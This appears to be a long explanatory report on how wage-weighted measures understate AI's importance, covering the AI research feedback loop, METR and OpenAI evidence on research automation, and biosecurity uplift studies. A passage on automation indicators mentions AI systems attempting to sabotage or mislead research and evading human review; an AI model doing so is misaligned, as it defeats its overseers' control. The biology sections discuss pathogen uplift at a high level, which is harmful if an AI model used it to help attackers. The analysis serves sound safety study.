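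Even when automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, growth can rise slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of this feedback, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI follows the pattern of the private business sector. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry instead, income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Restrepo also models AI that does science, and finds that growth keeps pace with computing power but never becomes infinite.

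AI research could therefore have a large effect even if its static wage share is small. Its feedback is especially direct because AI systems can do the research themselves, but the existence of feedback doesn't prove that the effect is large. The size of the effect depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### Harm to other people

A wage reflects what the buyer gains from the work, and it doesn't fall when the work harms someone else. Suppose a criminal gang pays a hacker $50,000 to break into a hospital, collects a ransom of $1 million, and causes $20 million of losses in cancelled operations and repairs. A perfect record of the hacker's income would show only $50,000, and the official wage survey wouldn't include that income at all.

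Even a perfect survey would record almost no wages for some harmful skills. Very few people want to pay someone to start an epidemic, so a measure that weights skills by what buyers spend on them gives that ability a weight near zero, whether the epidemic would kill ten people or ten million.

Externalities, the costs that fall on outsiders, are a more basic problem for Hulten's theorem than large changes are. Baqaee and Farhi's correction for large changes still assumes an efficient economy, and an economy in which people can profit by harming others is not efficient. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones applies the point to AI companies, which do not bear the risks they impose on everyone else.

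The slides also include a way to price the missing losses. Officials often evaluate safety rules using the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Jones takes a value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year of GDP per head. Suppose an AI capability adds 0.01 percentage points to every American's risk of dying in a given year. At Jones's value, that costs each person $1,000, or $340 billion across 340 million people, which is more than five times the combined earnings of everyone in the six occupations.

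The 0.01% is only an illustration, and the total changes in proportion to it. We can't get the right figure from a pay survey, because it depends on what the AI enables people to do and how well others can stop them.

Wages capture part of the harm a capability could do when possible victims pay for protection. A bank that expects attacks hires security analysts, and governments pay people to guard against epidemics. But a bank has little reason to pay to prevent losses that would fall on other banks or their customers. Pay for protection also depends on what people currently fear, so the possible victims of a new capability may not have hired anyone yet.

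### When one success is enough

Most paid work has to be done repeatedly. A country needs millions of hours of teaching and cleaning each week, so an AI that taught one brilliant lesson a year would have little economic value. But one successful release of a dangerous pathogen could be a catastrophe, even if nobody managed it again.

Jones thinks we can manage nuclear weapons because so few people have them. If everyone had one, one person using theirs would be enough to cause disaster. The number of people who could do the harm matters much more than the hours they would spend on it.

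Weak links can also protect us, because a complicated attack usually needs many steps to go right, and failure at any of them may stop it. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a group without AI has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If 100 groups try, there is about a 9% chance that at least one succeeds.

If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 70%, a single group's chance becomes 0.7^10, or about one in 35. With 100 groups, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 94%. If each group works for 5,000 hours, together they work fewer than three hours for every million that Americans work in a year.

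These calculations assume that the groups fail independently, but real groups may not. If they all depend on the same AI and it gives wrong advice about the seventh step, all 100 may fail there. AI may also leave one step as hard as before, for example because it requires manual skill or a material that is difficult to buy. A 30% success rate at just one of the ten steps would more than halve each group's chance. Wages don't show which step is hardest, which is a good reason to test capabilities directly.

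A wage-weighted test may also set the wrong standard for success, because employers usually want reliability. A program that breaks into only one computer in 50 could be very useful to a criminal who can try thousands of them, while a bookkeeping program with the same success rate is useless.

### Farming and the choice of year

The analysis so far has held wage shares fixed, but AI will change them. In the 1% example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, a tenfold rise in productivity cuts the sector's share of the economy to 0.1%. Its product becomes so cheap that buyers spend less on it in total, even though they get more of it. A tenfold fall in productivity raises the share to 9.2%, because buyers bid up the price of what remains.

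Farming is the best-known case of a shrinking share. More than half of England's workers were once in agriculture, according to *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, and very few are now. If work is weighted by its share of the economy at that time, machines that could do all the farm work would have met OpenAI's bar of "most economically valuable work", but by today's shares they do only a tiny part of it. Investment firm Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* explains that farm prices collapsed as machines took over, and that workers moved to other industries.

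ParrotRobot thinks the natural solution is to wait until the economy has adjusted, and to count AI as AGI if it can still do more than half of the valuable work. By then, AI would be earning more than half of GDP. A user called robo disagrees and would measure by today's values. In robo's example, someone in 1800 asks how much of the modern economy consists of mechanised farming and learns that the share is tiny. The share for top hats is tiny too, so they might conclude that neither invention would matter much.

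ParrotRobot replies that fixed weights also have a problem, because ordinary software could gradually take over half of today's tasks over 50 years without anybody feeling that AGI had arrived. Both objections seem right. Weights from a fixed year are better for measuring how much AI has changed the world since then, while up-to-date weights better show how much of people's current work it can do. Davidson wanted to measure a transition from a known starting point, so his choice of 2020 weights makes sense.

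Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, regards the problem as fatal to the definition. He argues that people will keep inventing new work in response to what machines can do, and that we can't know in advance what it will be. He also imagines taking a language model back a thousand years. It would have the same abilities as now but little economic value, because most people needed help with cows and wheat. He concludes that the economic definition is relative to a time and a culture, and that AGI is a useless concept anyway.

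Fixed weights keep the three fields at well under 1% of wages, and up-to-date weights might lower their share further as AI improves. If AI made finding software flaws almost free, people who do it by hand would earn less, and the skill would lose weight just as it became available to far more attackers. Restrepo's model leads to a similar result. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all work, a person's wage depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them, so a dangerous skill could earn a very low wage if a machine needs little computing power to perform it.

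The share could instead rise if AI attacks created a large demand for human defenders. That rise would be informative, but only after the attacks had begun.

### What wage weights measure well

Wage weights are a good measure of how much paid work AI could displace. The imaginary System A, which can do 60% of paid work but nothing in the three fields, could take over work that now earns Americans about $6.5 trillion a year. System B, which can do only the work in those three fields, could replace about $62 billion of wages, based on the count of six occupations. A government worried about unemployment or income tax should be far more concerned about System A.

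The weights can also show which workers are most exposed. Anthropic estimates that software developers account for 19% of the total productivity gain and general and operations managers for about 6%, while construction and restaurants contribute much less. Anthropic (2026) refined the method by also accounting for how often Claude succeeds at each task and how important the task is within the job. By this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

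The weights measure what AI could take over, but employers may still keep the workers. Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when a machine does part of a job well, the rest of the job can become more valuable.

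## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

When an AI finds a way to improve AI software, the improved AI is a more productive researcher and can look for the next improvement. This *software feedback loop* doesn't require building new chip factories first. It might speed up with each round, or it might slow down.

### The loop on fixed hardware

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI that can do all of the company's research. The copies find a way to run the AI equally well with half the computing power, so the same chips can now run 20,000 copies. Twice as many researchers are now looking for another improvement of the same size, but it is harder to find because the easiest ideas have already been used.

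A simple equation covers both effects:

growth rate of S = k × E^a × S^(−b)

S is software quality, measured by how little computing power the software needs to reach a given result. E is research effort. The exponent a is the return to effort, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The constant k sets the starting speed.

While people do the research, E depends on how many of them the company can hire. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

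growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, growth accelerates. If a is smaller, growth slows, though the software keeps improving. If they are equal, each doubling takes as long as the last.

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, then when the number of copies doubles, the extra effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress becomes about 1.07 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.93, times as long as the last one. If a is 0.4 instead, the next doubling takes 2^0.1, or 1.07, times as long.

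These effects compound slowly. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about six and a half months in the first case and more than 22 months in the second. If the first case continued forever, the doubling times would add up to only about 15 years, after which S would be infinite. Real software has limits, so at some point a must fall or b must rise.

The equation also allows a large jump in the speed of progress without any lasting acceleration. When a company automates its research, the AI may immediately supply many times as much effort as the staff did. Progress would then be much faster than before even if a is less than b, but in that case it would slow down from that higher speed.

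### Estimates of the ratio

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focus on the ratio a/b, which they call r. It is roughly how many times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. They conclude from the empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up AI progress.

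Automated research may speed up AI progress, but this is uncertain. A follow-up from Forethought, the research organisation that published the original paper, uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Epoch AI's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models give substantial probability to values above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1.

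The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It keeps b at 0.5, which is only an assumption, and starts with a doubling that takes one year.

| r | a − b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 30 years |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.07 times as long | 14 years |
| 1 | 0 | Equally long | 10 years |
| 1.2 | +0.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years |
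| 3.6 | +1.3 | 0.41 times as long | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Under Forethought's range, this could take anywhere from under two years to 30 years. The middle value gives a gentle acceleration.

The range is hard to narrow because nobody has good data on research effort or on the progress it produces. AI companies don't publish how much effort they put into software, and headcount is a poor substitute. The resulting progress is also difficult to separate from the effect of growing computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger. Some of the gain that seems to come from a good idea therefore comes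 from having more chips to use it on. A company with fixed hardware wouldn't get that part of the gain, so estimates based on past progress may be too high for the case that matters here.

Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from using more computing power in development. If so, a company whose computing power stopped growing would have to improve its software twice as fast to keep overall progress at the old speed. In practice, chips keep improving and companies keep buying them, so the software feedback loop would add to hardware growth.

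### The computing bottleneck

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, because testing involves training a model or at least running one. Even a very large number of brilliant researchers would discover little if they had very few chips.

The *elasticity of substitution* from the last section is useful again here, this time for how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments. Let L be research labour, C the computing power available for experiments, both compared with their starting levels, and θ the elasticity. If the two inputs start with equal shares, then

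E = [½ × L^((θ−1)/θ) + ½ × C^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Suppose θ is 0.7 and C stays at 1. The exponent on L is then −3/7, so as L grows without limit its term shrinks to zero. That leaves

E = (½)^(−7/3) = 2^(7/3) ≈ 5.04

Unlimited research labour raises research output only about fivefold. With a = 0.6, this makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. After that, E cannot rise any further, so the feedback loop stops speeding up progress even though r is above 1, and progress slows as ideas keep getting harder to find.

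| Research labour | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rises tenfold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Rises without limit | 2 | 5 | 512 | No limit |

In the top row, where labour only doubles, the four columns are almost identical. They differ much only once automation is extensive, so the question is hard to settle with historical data.

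Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue that the bottleneck is serious and, separately, that research needs broad skills. They expect automated researchers to run short of experiments and data long before they run out of ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using staff and computing figures from four leading AI companies. Their result depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If any size will do, labour and computing replace each other easily, with an elasticity well above 1. If experiments must be nearly as large as the company's best model, the elasticity is close to zero and adding researchers hardly helps.

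The main reply also depends on this. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If doubling the quality of its software lets a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, then C in effect doubles along with L. E doubles too, whatever the elasticity, and the ceiling disappears. But if a company has chips for ten full-sized experiments a month and only full-sized experiments are informative, it can still run just ten, however efficient its software.

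A company might also need fewer experiments if its researchers chose them better. Chan and colleagues mention early evidence that AI could help with this. In one experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. An AI that can rule out bad ideas without testing them saves computing power. However, its predictions rely on the results of earlier experiments, and may get worse for ideas less like those already tried.

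### The speed-up at Anthropic

This dispute was theoretical until recently. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interview staff and see internal data on training, computing and unreleased models.

According to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop. METR thinks AI's work on AI research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The public part of the assessment relies mainly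 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, because software is only one source of progress and researchers' labour is only one input to better software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much more labour is needed. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that labour and the other input to software, computing for experiments, matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times.

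Cotra then corrects for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to maintain the new speed. After several months, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

If we add a bottleneck to the first part of the calculation, with θ at 0.7, software progress at 2 to 3 times the old speed would take about 5 to 26 times as much labour, instead of 4 to 9. With θ at 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because E can never rise above 2. So if METR's central estimate is right and AI labour is the cause, a severe bottleneck already seems unlikely.

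Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches the same conclusion by breaking the loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first step and a little more confident about the third. Davidson thinks they rule out the strong bottleneck some economists have proposed at the second step, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Davidson concludes that the evidence for accelerating progress "doesn't feel overwhelming at all". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it 2 to 3 times as fast, and doubts that the world can handle that.

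METR's central estimate could still be wrong. If the true figure is 1.3, the low end of the range, software would need to improve only about 1.6 times as fast, assuming it used to account for half of progress. Quadrupling labour would achieve that even with θ at 0.5, so a severe bottleneck would still be possible. Some of the faster progress may also have little to do with automated research. Davidson mentions gains from reinforcement learning, which let the same effort improve AI more.

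Outsiders also have little chance to check the reasoning behind the conclusion about bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help other AI developers, which is a good commercial reason. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are quite uncertain about how to put it together.

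The staff's twelvefold estimate deserves the least weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Time horizons

METR also tests publicly available models directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its best-known measure, the *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length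 at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When the AI completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's reliability varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

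*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

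The new tests also include work that a computer can't mark automatically, and models were much weaker at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first test is fairly similar to a senior researcher's work, which is to think of something worth finding out and a way to find it out. Models are improving on such tasks, but if these tasks remain a bottleneck, faster coding will speed up overall progress less than the 27 hours might suggest.

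*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming, as METR does, that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it isn't a reason to discount the recent growth, because the best models passed that range long ago.

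In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) examines the human task times that METR compares models against. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, ignoring those who gave up. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

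A bigger problem here is that METR's tasks differ from a job. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and METR compares the AI with someone new to the project. A researcher who has spent two years on a company's training code might do a "27-hour" task in an afternoon. METR also found in earlier work that AI does much worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a computer checks whether it passes.

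### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published figures showing that its staff were writing more code and running more experiments with AI agents. But it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It also said that people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

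OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, emphasises this contrast. It is a little surprising, since writing code is usually what AI does best, though this code has to run fast on enormous numbers of chips.

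Real tasks are better evidence than test tasks in one respect, because nobody designed them to be easy to mark. But the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they handed over only work that the agents seemed likely to manage, the 46% is too high for research as a whole. If they chose more ambitious tasks as the models improved, the rise from 23% understates how much better the models got. The figures cover only what the agents attempted, so they don't measure what share of all research at OpenAI the agents could do.

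Suppose an agent with a 46% success rate tries ten tasks that would each take a researcher three hours. The researcher spends half an hour checking each result, then does the failed tasks by hand. Checking takes 5 hours and redoing an average of 5.4 failed tasks takes 16.2 hours, so the work takes 21.2 hours instead of 30, which is a 1.4-fold speed-up. If checking took no time, the speed-up would be 1.85-fold.

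These numbers are far from tenfold. The difference may come from work that the calculation leaves out. Agents can succeed more often at shorter tasks, work through the night, and run experiments that no person would have had time for. A failed attempt may also be useful if it leaves the researcher with half the code. The tenfold figure is also for Anthropic, whose internal models may be better or more widely used. But the gap is large enough to justify some caution about the tenfold figure, which Cotra calls very uncertain.

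### From wages to computing

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reported the company's previous figure of about $600 in early September, when some researchers were already using more than $7,000 a day. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day in the newer data. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures this growth at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, because those prices include a profit margin.

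At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000. That is more than twice the pay assumed for a frontier AI researcher in the narrow count, though less than Anthropic spends on its average employee.

A wage share doesn't include any of this spending. The 10,000 researchers in the narrow count earn $2.9 billion a year, or 0.03% of American wages. If each of them started using as much AI as the median researcher at OpenAI, their employers would spend another $6 billion a year on research at list prices, twice what they spend on the salaries, but the wage share of AI research would still be 0.03%.

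If the companies found they could manage with half as many researchers and spent the savings on computing, the wage share would fall to a little over 0.01%. Research might be faster than ever, but anyone judging its importance by that share would conclude that it had become less important.

The share might also rise for a while, as radiologists' pay has. Chan and colleagues expect people's work to become more valuable before full automation, so companies might hire more researchers or pay them more. Once AI could do the research without them, those wages could collapse. So even someone who followed AI companies' payrolls closely couldn't tell from them how much of the research was automated.

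An AI's score on a wage-weighted measure of AGI with fixed weights would at least rise with each part of AI research that it can take over, but taking over the whole job would add only 0.03 percentage points on the narrow count.

### What to measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and of the effects of that automation. The closest substitute for the wage share is the *capital share* of research spending, the percentage spent on computing instead of people. If a company spends $1 billion on its researchers and $4 billion on computing, its capital share is 80%. A rise could be a sign that computers are taking over work from people, and a company's accountants could easily calculate it.

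The indicator is ambiguous on its own. Suppose the company doubles its computing budget to $8 billion. Its capital share rises to 89% whether it uses the extra chips to train a larger model or to automate research by running agents that do its researchers' work. Chan and colleagues therefore also want to know how companies divide their computing power among activities, because automation should shift it towards running models internally.

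Another proposal is to track how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers, perhaps with an AI to sort the activities, would record how long they spend writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and sitting in meetings, and how long they spend instructing AI agents and checking the results. A shift from the first group of activities to the second would be strong evidence of automation, of a kind that no benchmark can provide. The records would also show how much checking people do. If agents write ten times as much code and people spend the same number of hours reviewing it, each line gets a tenth of the review time.

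This approach also has weaknesses. Time spent on a task is a poor indicator of the quality of the work, software can't record the thinking people do away from work, and a company may reassign staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Employees may also dislike being monitored. Still, OpenAI's November report has sections on agent use compared with labour costs and on how researchers allocate their time, so at least one company is already collecting similar data.

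Several of the other indicators help to separate AI's ability from its effect. Tests on research tasks give early warning of what AI could do, and experiments that compare people, AI and mixed teams show whether people still add anything. Improvements in computing efficiency, meaning the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given score, come closest to measuring S in the feedback equation. A large and sustained increase would suggest that the loop was speeding up but wouldn't prove it, because a company could get the same increase from better data or larger training runs.

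Companies can also count researchers, though Chan and colleagues warn that the number might stay high until automation is almost complete. They would also survey staff, despite the problems METR found with surveys, mainly because surveys are cheap and allow comparisons between teams. If AI speeds up staff working on capabilities much more than staff working on safety, it matters less that both groups exaggerate the speedup.

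The remaining indicators are about control. They include how often AI systems try to sabotage or mislead the research process, how many errors human reviewers miss, how much AI contributes to important decisions such as launching a training run, and which actions it may take without permission. These are useful because the amount of research a company automates does not determine how safe that automation is. More AI involvement in important decisions would be more worrying if undetected errors were also rising.

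AI companies have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A rival could learn from a breakdown of computing use which line of research looks promising, and a count of sabotage attempts could frighten customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive indicators, perhaps publishing only industry totals, while outside researchers estimate computing use and headcounts from public sources. However, the feedback loop could start at a single company, and industry totals would not show whether one company was far ahead of the others.

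## Laboratory biology: few workers, very large possible harm

People in the four biology occupations counted earlier earn about $31 billion a year in the US. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the country about $16 trillion, enough to pay those biologists for more than 500 years. Nearly half of this was lost output, and the rest was from deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that lost output alone would total $13.8 trillion worldwide through 2024. These figures show how much harm a pandemic can do, wherever the virus came from.

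A disease can do this much damage because it spreads without anyone doing further work. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infections and about a million in the twentieth. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or stay at home, but the harm still depends on how the disease spreads and how well people respond, and hardly at all on the number of hours spent in a laboratory.

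Very few people want to start an epidemic that could reach their own families, and most who tried would probably fail. The expected harm is therefore far below $16 trillion. But if AI raised the yearly chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 by 0.2 percentage points, the expected cost to the US would rise by about $32 billion a year, slightly more than these biologists earn in total.

### Aum Shinrikyo

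A weapons programme can fail even with plenty of money and staff. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group with thousands of members, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It recruited science graduates and attempted several attacks, but there is no record of any deaths from them. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a study published in 2011, judged the biological programme a failure and the chemical one much more capable.

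People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger can point to failures like Aum's, since the group could read the scientific literature and still failed. How much AI would have helped depends on what the group lacked. A chatbot might have made little difference if Aum lacked manual skill, but a good AI adviser might have made a large difference if it lacked somebody who could work out why an experiment had failed.

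Researchers call this difference *uplift*, meaning how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what it would be with the tools they already had. An AI might provide uplift by supplying knowledge, troubleshooting practical work, or designing something new.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting on a screen

The evidence is strongest for knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting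 the best possible results from them.

AI also does very well on written questions about troubleshooting. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported that year that models had surpassed PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting. More recently, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test with images, compared with an expert average of 22%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026). Anthropic's two previous models scored 55% and 59%, so the test no longer shows much difference between the company's recent models.

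Deciding what to do next in a real project is harder than answering a question that has a correct answer. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records that laboratories had at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked the agents to choose the next step. It graded each answer on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but one-sentence hints showed that they had relevant knowledge they weren't using. They may have lost some marks for sensible choices that differed from the laboratory's.

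### The trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether any of this helps people do practical work is a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

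The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also took about six days less on that task, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked in the study. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with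 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

One of the models available to the AI group was o3, which had beaten 94% of the experts on paper.

The results surprised forecasters too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasts for completing the core tasks, 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI, were too high for both groups and wrong about the gap between them.

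With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference. Even a rise from 6% to 12% would double the number of amateurs who succeed.

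### Hands-on skill and bad advice

Much in the trial supports the sceptics. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual work best by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, and people without it more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

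Although the participants were paid, 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. They didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. A criminal would have to do all of this, probably in secret. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and might include somebody with experience.

Hands-on skill was also less of a barrier in one task, growing cells, than the researchers had expected. People usually learn to do this from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

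Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation for many of the failures. Their reanalysis, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, used the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with picking the right components and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct components, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones.

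| AI group in this task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded after making the right choice, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) by the new count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice before their hands-on skill could matter, and the models had frequently given bad advice.

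If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be more careful at the bench. It also doesn't cover the later tasks, which they might have failed anyway.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This affects how we should read the trial, because its models are well over a year old. The trial is still the best evidence about novices in a laboratory, but no repeat with current models seems to have been published. A repeat might find a much larger effect, or it might find that novices with better advice fail at the next manual step instead.

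### Design

AI can already produce biological designs that work. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how researchers at the Arc Institute used an AI model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs they built produced new viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and they were modelled on one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology. Skilled people selected, built and tested the designs, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

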